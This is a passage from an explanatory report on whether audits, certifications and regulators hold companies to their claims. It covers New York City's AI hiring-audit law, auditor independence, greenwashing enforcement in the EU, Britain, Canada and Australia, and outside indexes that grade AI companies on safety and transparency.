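Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the law covers a tool only if its output is the only factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrides conclusions reached another way. Two employers using the same software can therefore reach different answers, depending on how much weight each says it gives the tool's score.

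In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested how this worked in practice. In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer, as a keen applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so other parts of the job market may differ.

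These low figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may have used no such tool, or decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the law required one.

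Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for audits of tools the law covered and then kept the audits private. A lawyer might well advise this, because publishing a low ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination suit, which could cost far more than the fine. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation.

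Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, warns that the Trump administration is attacking disparate-impact protections. Burrows chaired the federal agency that enforces them in employment. If federal cases become rarer, employers will have less reason to hide a bad audit but also less reason to fix the tool, although applicants can still sue.

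### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and the search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central list. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits.

Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios out of 386. The two results are closer than they look, because Wright and colleagues counted ratios, while the later study counted audits. An audit reports a ratio for each sex, racial group and combination of the two, so a single low ratio puts an audit in the 53%. The later study also covered many more audits.

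Even the good ratios are uncertain, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose *n* applicants said they belonged to a group, the tool selected *s* of them, and another *x* applicants did not state their group. If all *x* belonged to this group, its true selection rate could be anywhere from *s*/(*n* + *x*), if the tool rejected all *x*, to (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*), if it selected all *x*.

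For example, suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.8. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If they were all women, the women's selection rate would be 27% if none of the 50 were selected and 60% if all were, so their impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing demographic data, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They accept that these applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the applicants with missing data resembled the others, the share fell to 28%.

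Other problems concerned where the data came from:

- Auditors may use "test data" if an employer has too little of its own. Some generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which reveals nothing about the tool.
- Auditors may pool data from several employers, so an employer can rely on an audit containing few or none of its own applicants. Reports on HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to share the same underlying results.
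- Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which mostly removed Indigenous applicants.
- They may also exclude particular periods if they disclose it, according to Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*.

Companies still used these audits as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not say how many applicants were in each group. This is a product claim like IntelliVision's "zero gender or racial bias", and such a limited audit would not substantiate it. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone.

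Some of the lead researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against algorithmic discrimination, but they released their data and code. Auditors also criticize the law. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who sell software for complying with the law, report problems with its data requirements, the groups it covers and its metrics.

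### How the city enforced it

For the law's first two years, enforcement relied on complaints. The state comptroller reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

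The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including staff training and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

The department has since become more aggressive in general. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the FTC under Lina Khan, now leads the department, which has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Better enforcement could catch employers that publish defective audits or none at all, but it can't hold tools to a pass mark, because the law doesn't set one.

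### Independence and access

Local Law 144 requires an auditor with no financial stake in the outcome. But the employer chooses and pays the auditor, who may lose clients by giving them failing results.

How auditors are chosen, paid and checked can affect whether they report truthfully. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year pollution experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories hired and paid their own environmental auditors as usual. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the legal limit, and their factories cut pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it does not show how much of the improvement came from the central fund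 alone. An AI version would also need a defined standard, like the legal limit, because without one nobody could tell whether an auditor had wrongly passed a system.

Even an honest auditor may lack the access needed to judge a hiring tool. Most employers rent these tools, and Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's model or training data. Cen and Alur add that New York's rules mostly let the auditor decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor who relies on the vendor's explanations can also be misled by the fairwashing described earlier.

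Proposals for reform borrow heavily from financial auditing. Farley and Lansang (2025) want governments to require audits by professionals who follow set standards under public oversight. These audits would cover the data, the model and the way the customer uses it. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, argue that internal audits easily become "safety-washing" and that industry-led audits lack credibility. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, call the field "muddled and imprecise" and find that only some audits lead to any accountability. Financial auditing has had its own scandals, but accountants can lose their licences for approving false figures, while AI auditors generally aren't licensed.

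### What a certificate certifies

A certificate condenses an assessment into something a company can put on its website, and buyers may assume it covers more than it does.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main international standard for managing AI. To earn a certificate, an organisation must show an outside body that it has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. The standard sets no maximum gap between men's and women's error rates, so a vendor could find a gap, record it, judge it acceptable under its own criteria and keep its certificate. The certificate therefore supports a promise about process, such as "we assess our systems for bias", but not the claim that a product is unbiased.

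Some other marks are more informative about the product. The engineering association IEEE runs the CertifAIEd programme, which assesses individual systems against criteria including algorithmic bias. Once the relevant rules of the EU's AI Act apply, hiring tools will need a CE mark, the symbol already found on toys and electrical goods. For most of these tools the developer checks its own compliance, so the mark will mean that the developer has declared the product lawful and can face penalties if it isn't. The EU has stricter rules for sustainability labels, which must be based on a certification scheme or come from a public authority.

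### When the certifier breaks its promise

Certifiers make promises too, and the FTC has enforced one. TRUSTe sold privacy seals, which websites displayed to show that their handling of personal data met its standards. It told the public that it rechecked every certified company each year, but in November 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped this check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013.

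TRUSTe had also become a for-profit company in 2008 without making its clients update privacy policies that described it as a non-profit, using wording TRUSTe had supplied. The commissioners voted 5–0 for the settlement, though Maureen Ohlhausen dissented in part. TRUSTe paid $200,000, less than $200 for each missed check. The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved the following March, bars TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process or giving other companies the means to do so.

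The case is a useful precedent for AI, although a settlement doesn't bind courts. A certifier that promises to retest a hiring tool every year and doesn't is in TRUSTe's position, and an auditor that gives a vendor false wording for its advertisements might be too. But the FTC did not accuse TRUSTe of having weak standards, or allege that the websites it failed to recheck had misused data. The case therefore offers little basis for action against a certifier that carries out an undemanding test as promised.

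Easy tests can also attract untrustworthy companies. Years before the settlement, the economist Benjamin Edelman compared websites and found that those with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without it. A seal is most useful to a company that people would otherwise distrust, so such companies have the most reason to buy one that is easy to get. Fairness labels could attract them for the same reason.

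### The case for imperfect audits

Manheim and colleagues think current approaches to auditing can be actively harmful. False assurance is harmful because an employer that trusts a "passed" label may stop looking for problems, and an applicant may drop a justified complaint.

A published audit, however, gives outsiders something to check. Gerchick and colleagues could show that auditors had used random scores because the auditors disclosed it in their reports. Because 32 companies had put their results online, the comptroller could find problems the city had missed. A company that says only that it "takes fairness seriously" doesn't open itself to this kind of scrutiny. The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, also credits audits by journalists and academics with spurring campaigns against harmful systems.

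So far, mainly researchers and regulators have benefited. Wright and colleagues' students often couldn't find an audit or a notice even after clicking through more than a dozen pages, and none of the reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. But the law did change at least one employer's practice. The employer told the researchers that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City, though it used them elsewhere.

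Gerchick and colleagues recommend inexpensive improvements. Employers would file their audits with the regulator, which would post them all in one place. Employers would also keep old audits online, use a standard format that software can read, and state the tool's version and the dates of the data. Outsiders could then see whether a tool's results had worsened since the previous year. This is often impossible now because many employers replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address.

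## How are false green claims policed, and does it work?

Governments police green claims by banning vague words, demanding evidence and fining companies, while campaign groups bring complaints and lawsuits. Companies withdraw or reword misleading claims in response. There is much less evidence that they then cut their pollution, and some react by saying nothing about the environment.

### How many green claims are doubtful?

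Campaigners often say that over half of the green claims made in the EU are vague, misleading or unfounded. EEB's *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier*, a press release from a federation of environmental groups, repeats the figure. Out-Law, a law firm's news service, reports that some 40% are unfounded. Both figures come from a study the European Commission published in 2020, which assessed 150 claims about many kinds of product for clarity, accuracy and support. It found 53% vague, misleading or unfounded, and 40% without supporting evidence. Even if the sample had been random, its size would give a margin of error of about eight points either way.

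Consumer authorities also run sweeps, in which officials search many websites for one kind of problem at about the same time. The results look alike, but they measure different things:

| Review | What officials checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Commission study, 2020 | 150 claims | 53% vague, misleading or unfounded |
| EU sweep, published January 2021 | 344 online claims that already looked doubtful | 42% probably false or deceptive |
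| International sweep led by Britain and the Netherlands, published January 2021 | Almost 500 websites | 40% appeared to mislead |
| Australian sweep, 2022 | 247 businesses | 57% made claims that raised concerns |

Officials in the EU sweep chose the 344 claims because they looked suspicious, so the 42% figure does not show how many green claims overall are deceptive. In 59% of these cases, the company had not offered evidence that a shopper could easily find, though some of those companies may have had good evidence on file. The officials were also recording suspicions, which a full investigation might not have confirmed.

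### Banning vague words and uncertified labels

EU countries have had to apply a new law on green claims since 27 September 2026. Clancy (2026), in *What to know about the EU's updated anti-greenwashing law*, describes it as stricter and more prescriptive than its predecessor. The law, European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024), adds several practices to a list of sales methods that are unfair in all circumstances. If an authority finds one of them, it doesn't have to show that the practice misled anyone. The list now bans:

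- generic environmental claims such as "green" or "eco-friendly", unless the company can demonstrate officially recognised excellent performance
- claims about a whole product or business that are true of only part of it
- claims that a product is climate neutral because the company paid for emission cuts elsewhere
- sustainability labels that come from neither a public authority nor a certification scheme
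- advertising a legal requirement for all products of that kind as if it were a special feature.

A company can usually escape the ban on generic claims by being specific. "Climate-friendly packaging" is generic, but a statement that the factory used only renewable energy to make the packaging is not, provided the company puts the details clearly in the same advertisement or on the same package. Authorities can then check whether the statement is true. However, Gros (2026) explains in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* that an airline can no longer advertise a flight as carbon-neutral on the basis that it paid someone to plant trees.

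The rules treat promises about the future differently because nobody can yet test whether they are true. A company that advertises an environmental target must publish a detailed and realistic plan with measurable goals, deadlines and resources. An independent expert must regularly check the company's progress, and consumers must be able to read the findings. Authorities judge such promises case by case, but a company that sincerely promises to be carbon neutral by 2040 without setting any money aside would struggle to meet these requirements.

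The directive's rules on sustainability labels can also cover a badge that is only about how a company treats people. The directive defines a sustainability label as "any voluntary trust mark, quality mark or equivalent, either public or private" that promotes a product, process or business "by reference to its environmental or social characteristics, or both". Examples of social characteristics in its introductory text include working conditions, respect for human rights, gender equality, inclusion and "equal treatment and opportunities for all".

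A company may display a private label only if an outside body certifies compliance under published rules. The scheme must be open to all traders on fair terms, and its owner must consult experts and others with an interest when drawing up the requirements. A third party independent of both the scheme's owner and the company must monitor compliance, and the scheme must be able to suspend or withdraw the label. TRUSTe, which skipped annual checks, would have had trouble meeting these conditions. But the directive lets each scheme set its own requirements, so a label with weak requirements can still qualify.

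The rules are weaker for social claims made without a label. The ban on generic claims covers only environmental ones. A shop therefore needs proof of excellent performance to call a shirt "eco-friendly", but an authority has to decide case by case whether "ethically made" is misleading. The directive makes that decision easier by adding social characteristics to the list of product features about which a company may not mislead consumers.

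It is too early to say how well any of this works. The Commission doesn't have to report on the directive until September 2031, and the EEB was still urging governments to apply it promptly when it took effect.

### The EU's missing method of proof

The EU had planned a second law, the Green Claims Directive, to set out how companies should prove their claims. The Commission's March 2023 proposal would have required companies to assess a claim scientifically and get an independent verifier's approval before using it.

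European Parliament's *Substantiating and communicating green claims* reports that Parliament and the national governments had each settled their positions by June 2024 and were negotiating a final text. On 20 June 2025, three days before the third round of talks was due, the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal, objecting that the law might cover some 30 million very small businesses. The talks stopped, but the Commission still listed the proposal as pending that October.

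On 4 November 2026, the European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) proposed dropping draft laws that "have failed to secure sufficient support" from Parliament and the governments. Austria's chamber of commerce (WKÖ, 2026) said the Green Claims proposal was among them and was now definitively being withdrawn. It welcomed the withdrawal, saying it would spare companies extra bureaucracy and expense.

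Gros describes the result as half of a two-part system. Companies may no longer make unfounded environmental claims, but they have no clear way to prove that a claim is well founded. This is hardest on an honest company, which may pay for a careful study and then find that one country's authorities accept its method and another's don't. A 2025 Out-Law comment also warned that withdrawal could embolden less scrupulous traders.

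### Armani's claims about its workers

Italy used its existing consumer law to punish claims about social responsibility a year before the new directive applied. In the summer of 2025, its competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, fined Giorgio Armani and a subsidiary €3.5 million. According to the Italian Competition Authority's *fine of 3.5 million euros on the companies Giorgio Armani S.p.A*, the companies made untruthful and unclear statements about their ethics between April 2022 and February 2025. The statements appeared in their code of ethics and on two websites, one called Armani Values.

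Armani had outsourced much of its production of leather bags and accessories to suppliers, who used subcontractors. At several workshops, safety devices had been removed from the machines to speed up production. Hygiene was inadequate, and many people worked wholly or partly off the books.

The authority could connect these conditions to the advertising because it had inspected the companies' files. One document described the aim of getting customers to buy partly because of the "values" that Armani's products conveyed. Another, from 2024, described the best workplaces observed as "at the limit of acceptability". When police inspected one workshop, they met an Armani quality controller who said he had visited it monthly for about six months.

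A US court dismissed Cigna's code of ethics as puffery, but the Italian authority treated Armani's code as marketing that could influence what people bought. The two cases involved different laws and audiences, and Armani's code came with much other material about its values. Still, the Italian case shows that a company can be liable for ethical language when a regulator has evidence of what the company did and of the language's commercial purpose.

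Norton Rose Fulbright's *Fashion and luxury newsletter* reports that Armani was fined under Articles 20 and 21 of Italy's Consumer Code, which cover unfair and misleading commercial practices. Armani rejected the accusation and said it would appeal, according to The Financial Express' *Giorgio Armani fined 3.5m euros for unfair practices* (2025). The €3.5 million fine was about 0.15% of the group's 2024 revenue of roughly €2.3 billion.

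The authority had opened a parallel investigation of Dior in July 2024. Bird & Bird's *Italian Competition Authority accepts Dior Group commitments* reports that it ended in May 2025, when the authority accepted commitments from the company. These included spending €2 million over five years to help victims of labour exploitation. Such commitments may do more for workers than a fine, which goes to the state, but accepting them meant the authority did not decide whether Dior had misled anyone.

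### Evidence before the claim

The United States has relied on guidance since 1992, when the FTC first published its Green Guides. The guides explain, with many examples, how the agency applies the law on deceptive advertising to environmental claims. Like the agency's policy statements, they are not binding.

The guides are based partly on research into what people think green claims mean. In one survey of 3,777 consumers for the FTC, 61% took an unqualified claim that a product was "green" or "eco-friendly" to mean that it contained recycled material, and about 27% took it to mean that the product did no environmental harm. Because no company is likely to have evidence for everything people read into these words, the guides advise against using them without a specific explanation. The guides accept an unqualified claim that a product is recyclable only if at least 60% of its buyers can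 recycle it where they live.

In 2022, Walmart and Kohl's agreed to pay a combined $5.5 million after the FTC accused them of selling rayon as bamboo and advertising it as environmentally friendly. Manufacturers can make rayon from bamboo, but the process uses toxic chemicals. The FTC could seek penalties for a first offence because it had sent both retailers warnings in 2010 about earlier rulings on the same practice. The FTC's current Green Guides date from 2012, and the agency began reviewing them in December 2022 but had not replaced them by 2025.

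Canada tried a stricter rule in June 2024, when Parliament amended the Competition Act to require companies to carry out an adequate and proper test before claiming that a product helps the environment. Companies also had to substantiate claims about a whole business, such as a plan to reach net zero, "in accordance with internationally recognized methodology". The company had to prove that it complied, and penalties could reach 3% of its worldwide revenue. From June 2025, campaign groups could also ask permission to take a case to the Competition Tribunal.

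But the Act did not list the methodologies that counted, and the Competition Bureau, which enforces it, took a year to publish its final guidance. Companies complained that they could not tell which claims were safe. Canada then narrowed the rule through Bill C-15, the legislation for its November 2025 budget. The bill removed the reference to an internationally recognised methodology and ended the right of private groups to bring cases over green claims about a business. Companies still need adequate and proper substantiation for these claims, and they still need to back claims about products with tests.

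The Canadian and European rules failed in different ways. Canada required a recognised method without saying which ones qualified, while the EU wrote detailed rules on method and could not get them passed. The FTC's guides have lasted longer, perhaps because they are only advice.

### Fines and penalties

Britain used to rely mainly on negotiation. According to Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, investigations by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) typically ended in undertakings, which are formal commitments by companies, with no sanction for past misconduct. In March 2024 the fashion retailers ASOS, Boohoo and George at Asda, which together sold more than £4.4 billion of clothes a year in Britain, signed such undertakings.

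The CMA's *Green claims* describes agreements in which retailers committed to using only accurate and clear green claims. They had to describe materials with specific terms such as "organic" or "recycled" instead of unexplained ones such as "eco" or "responsible". They also had to publish the criteria for including a garment in any range with a green name. None of the retailers paid a fine or admitted breaking the law.

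Since April 2025, the CMA has been able to decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law, fine it up to 10% of its turnover and order it to compensate customers. It opened 14 investigations in the first year and sent more than 150 advisory letters, according to the law firm Ashurst. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the CMA had opened 20 investigations, settled seven cases and imposed fines of over £11.8 million.

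The first fines are little guide to how the CMA will treat green claims. Euro Car Parks paid almost £500,000 for failing to answer a request for information. The AA, a motoring company, paid over £4 million for drip pricing, which means adding compulsory charges late in a purchase.

Even so, the possibility of a fine changes what a lawyer would advise a clothing company. Guidance the CMA published in January 2026 extends that risk to other companies in the supply chain. Taylor Wessing's *CMA guidance on making green claims across the supply chain* (2026) explains that a retailer may be repeating a manufacturer's claim merely by stocking the product, and that both may be liable. A claim can be misleading even if nobody intended it to be.

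Australia has punished misleading green claims to investors more heavily. In August 2024 a federal court ordered the pension provider Mercer to pay A$11.3 million. Mercer had told members its "Sustainable Plus" options excluded companies involved in alcohol, gambling and carbon-intensive fossil fuels. The options held shares in 15 alcohol producers, 19 gambling companies and 15 fossil fuel companies. Seven weeks later, the same court ordered the fund manager Vanguard to pay A$12.9 million. Vanguard had said it screened the bonds in an "ethically conscious" fund against ethical criteria, but many of the issuers had not been researched or screened. Vanguard found and reported the problem itself.

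Both cases relied on a general ban on misleading statements about financial services, which is still in force. The cases were straightforward because the funds had stated what they excluded or screened. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which brought the cases, could compare those statements with a list of the funds' investments. It would have been harder to prove that a fund was not "ethical".

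### Complaints and test cases

Watchdogs find many of the claims that regulators act on. Some complain to a body that can act quickly but has little power, which in Britain is often the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA). The ASA, which the advertising industry funds, can tell a company to withdraw an advertisement but cannot fine it. In June 2026 it banned advertisements by Adidas, Calvin Klein and Uniqlo as part of a wider investigation of greenwashing (Armstrong, 2026, *Adidas, Calvin Klein and Uniqlo ads banned over greenwashing*).

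Friends of the Earth complained to the ASA about PEFC, the world's largest timber certification body. Friends of the Earth and RimbaWatch, a Malaysian think tank, had investigated timber that British shops sold as sustainable. They found that timber certified under a Malaysian scheme endorsed by PEFC could still be associated with deforestation and violations of indigenous people's rights. *Tree-mendous defeat for greenwashing* (Speare-Cole, 2026) reports that PEFC agreed to revise claims on its British website after the ASA passed on the complaint. The complaint concerned only PEFC's public claims, so the agreement did not require the Malaysian scheme to change how it certifies forests.

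Consumer groups can challenge a whole industry by working together. In 2023 BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, complained to the European Commission about the climate claims of 17 airlines. In November 2025, after talks with the Commission and national authorities, 21 airlines promised to stop telling passengers that a payment could cancel out the emissions from their flight. Consumer groups have since complained about ENGIE, Eni Plenitude, Shell and TotalEnergies in BEUC's action *Switching off greenwashing*.

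Other groups go to court to establish what the law means. The Dutch group Fossielvrij sued the airline KLM over its "Fly Responsibly" campaign. In March 2024, an Amsterdam court ruled that 15 of the 19 statements it considered were misleading. Some were too vague, and others overstated the benefits of alternative fuels and tree planting. KLM had already stopped using the statements, so the court did not order a correction or a fine. The court also did not require KLM to warn customers that flying is currently unsustainable.

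The French case against TotalEnergies concerned promises about the future. Greenpeace France and two other groups challenged the company's statements that it aimed to be carbon neutral by 2050 and was a major player in the energy transition. In October 2025 a Paris court found these claims misleading because TotalEnergies was still expanding oil and gas production and had not made this clear to consumers. The court ordered the company to remove the claims, display the judgment on its website and pay each group €8,000. It rejected complaints about advertising for gas and biofuels.

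Neither judgment cost its target much money. But regulators and other campaign groups can now cite a ruling that a company's stated ambition may mislead consumers if its investments contradict it. Test cases are slow, though. The French groups sued in March 2022, and TotalEnergies could use the slogans for most of the three and a half years before it lost.

### Do companies change what they say?

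Some of the clearest figures come from British airline advertising. After ruling against several airlines in 2023, the ASA used software to check about 140,000 airline advertisements from a three-month period. In its report for 2024, it said only five obviously broke the rules on green claims. This suggests that a few published rulings can get a whole sector to comply, although there was no comparison group and the ASA was assessing its own work. Airlines were also facing lawsuits and BEUC's complaint at the time, which may explain some of the compliance.

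Regulators elsewhere have also got companies to change specific claims. In 2022 the Dutch consumer authority persuaded H&M and Decathlon to drop or clarify labels such as "Conscious" and "Ecodesign", and the companies gave a combined €900,000 to sustainability causes. Between April 2023 and June 2024 ASIC secured 37 corrections to what financial firms told investors. These cases show how companies responded when a regulator contacted them, but not how many others changed their claims out of caution or carried on as before.

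RepRisk, a data company, searches news and other public sources for accusations against businesses. It reported that the number of companies linked to greenwashing fell by 12% in the year to June 2024, the first fall in six years, but that severe cases rose by about 30%. Accusations are a poor measure of deception, because they also depend on how hard journalists and campaigners look and on how much companies say.

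Investment funds provide better evidence, because their names and holdings are on record. Since May 2025, existing European funds with words such as "sustainable" or "ESG" (environmental, social and governance) in their names have had to invest at least 80% of their money in line with that description. Most must also exclude certain fossil-fuel companies. The European Securities and Markets Authority, which wrote the rules, studied almost 1,000 notices that the 25 largest fund managers sent to investors. In 64% of cases the fund changed its name, and in 56% it changed its investment policy. Funds with more fossil-fuel holdings were more likely to drop the green terms.

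A clear rule therefore forced many funds to change either their names or their investments. The percentages cover only funds that had something to tell their investors, so they don't mean that 64% of all green funds changed their names.

### Do investors punish false claims?

Misato Sato and colleagues at the London School of Economics studied how 108 climate lawsuits between 2005 and 2021 affected the share prices of companies listed in the United States and Europe. They compared each company's share price around a filing or judgment with the price expected from the wider market's movements. On average, a filing or an unfavourable judgment reduced the company's value by 0.41%. For the largest fossil-fuel and cement producers, the fall was 0.57% after a filing and 1.5% after an unfavourable judgment.

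For a company worth €10 billion, 0.41% is €41 million, nearly 12 times Armani's fine. But 0.41% is also smaller than many companies' ordinary daily price movements, so an executive might not notice it. The cases included suits over pollution and permits as well as misleading statements, so the averages do not measure the cost of greenwashing alone.

An individual scandal can cost much more. DWS, a German fund manager, lost about 14% of its market value, or about €1 billion, in one day in August 2021, after reports that US authorities were investigating whether it had exaggerated its use of sustainability criteria. DWS later paid $19 million in the United States and €25 million in Germany over its green claims. Famous cases are a biased sample, though, because scandals that don't move the share price get less attention.

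### Greenhushing

A company can also avoid liability by leaving out green claims, even true ones. Suppose a truthful claim would earn a company €1 million, and losing a case over it would cost €20 million in fines, legal fees and lost trust. The company would expect to gain from the claim only if it thought its chance of losing was below 5%. If it can't tell what evidence a regulator will accept, it might put the chance at 10% and decide not to make the claim.

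Doubling the cost of losing to €40 million would cut the threshold to 2.5%, which would deter more liars but also more honest companies. A settled method of proof would help only honest companies, by reducing their chance of losing. This is the main argument for the half of the EU's system that failed, provided the method doesn't cost more than the claim is worth.

In 2011 the economists Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell modelled a company that can publicise its environmental successes and hide its failures, while activists may investigate and punish it for doing so. They predicted that this threat would make some companies disclose everything and others, particularly those with a mixed record, disclose nothing.

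Canada's 2024 amendment seemed to have this effect almost immediately. The Pathways Alliance, a group of six oil sands companies, removed all content from its website and blamed uncertainty about the new law. In April 2025, Royal Bank of Canada dropped its target of providing C$500 billion in sustainable finance, citing the law and problems with how it had measured progress.

It is hard to say whether the public lost useful information. The Competition Bureau was already investigating the Pathways Alliance's advertising, so some of the deleted content may have been misleading. If Royal Bank of Canada had measured its progress wrongly, dropping the target was more honest than keeping it. Calling a deletion greenhushing requires knowing that the claim was true.

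The best-known survey has a similar weakness, because the companies reported on themselves and South Pole, the consultancy that ran it, sells carbon credits and so had an interest in the subject. In 2022 it surveyed more than 1,200 companies with climate targets. Nearly a quarter of those with science-based targets did not plan to publicise them beyond the minimum.

In a study published in 2017, Xavier Font and colleagues audited 31 small tourism businesses in England's Peak District and found that they told customers about only 30% of what they did for the environment. The businesses worried less about regulators than about customers, who might think a green holiday less enjoyable or feel lectured. The study came out well before the recent laws, so companies' silence is not always a result of enforcement.

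### Do companies change what they do?

A company can satisfy most greenwashing rules by editing the claims on its website, without polluting less. KLM could lose its case without having to cancel any flights, and a clothing retailer can comply by replacing "sustainable" with "contains 30% recycled polyester". Shoppers get better information, which may gradually lead them to favor cleaner companies.

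Some rules do push companies to change their conduct, such as the EU's requirement for a funded plan and the rules on fund names. The rules on names led more than half of the funds in the European study to change their investment policies. But when a fund sells its oil shares, another investor buys them, and the oil company can carry on drilling.

Volkswagen advertised "clean diesel" cars while fitting them with software that cheated emissions tests. The FTC sued over the advertising, and American car buyers eventually got more than $9.5 billion back. More than 86% of those who completed a claim gave up their cars. But most of the pressure on Volkswagen came from air-pollution law, which it would have broken even without the advertising. The FTC also obtained its settlement before the Supreme Court restricted the agency's power to recover money for consumers.

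There is better evidence that companies cut emissions when they have to publish figures. Since 2013, companies listed on the main British stock market have had to report their greenhouse gas emissions every year. Benedikt Downar and colleagues compared these companies' factories and power stations with similar European sites whose owners did not have to report. Emissions at the British companies' sites fell by about 8% relative to the others. The researchers used emissions records from the EU's carbon market rather than the companies' own reports.

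Unlike a ban on false claims, that rule applies to every listed company, including those that would rather say nothing, and requires them to publish a number that investors and campaigners can compare from year to year. There seems to be no comparably strong study of whether bans or fines for greenwashing reduce pollution. Such a study would be hard to do, because companies that make green claims differ from those that don't, and governments often tighten pollution rules and advertising rules at the same time.

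## Who monitors AI companies' promises now, and what have they found?

Campaign groups, university researchers and a few individuals check whether AI companies keep their promises. They have found that companies keep some, weaken others and publish too little for outsiders to judge the rest. Most of these watchdogs look at safety or transparency, and very few test whether a product advertised as unbiased treats people fairly.

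### The AI Safety Index

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine AI companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year to put "reputational pressure" on companies to raise their standards. It reaches a grade in three steps:

1. Staff gather evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders tested a model before its release. They use company documents, news reports and test results, and they send each company a 35-question survey.
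2. They sort the evidence into six domains and send it to the experts, who give each company a letter grade in the domains they know about. The experts decide for themselves how much each indicator matters.
3. Staff turn the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. They average the experts' grades in each domain, then average the six domain scores.

One domain is existential safety, which covers a company's preparations for managing extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. If three experts gave a company C-, D+ and D, those grades would count as 1.7, 1.3 and 1.0 and average 1.33, a D+. Outsiders can't repeat this calculation with the real grades because the institute keeps each expert's grades confidential.

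| Company | Score, July 2026 | Grade | Previous grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded |

Letter grades can make small differences look large. OpenAI got a C for 2.28, but 2.30 would have been a C+, so its drop since the previous edition may be tiny. xAI fell further, but this may be partly because it did not return the survey, for the first time since the index began, and answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators.

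The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain red lines. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had set up a lasting alternative.

Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since spoken in favour of being able to slow or pause development. But they would slow or pause only if well-resourced rivals in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. It would be hard to catch a company breaking this promise, because those conditions may never arise.

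The Future of Life Institute is not neutral about AI policy. In early 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. Two of the seven experts who graded the companies founded advocacy groups, including Sneha Revanur of Encode, whose general counsel criticised OpenAI in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. One indicator in the index also gives companies credit for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could reject that policy position and still keep every safety promise it had made. However, the institute publishes the evidence it gave the experts, so readers who distrust the grades can examine it themselves.

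### Scores for disclosure

Researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies on how much they reveal. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, assessed 13 developers of general-purpose AI models. The criteria included whether a company disclosed where its training data came from, how much computing power it used and how people use its model. The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

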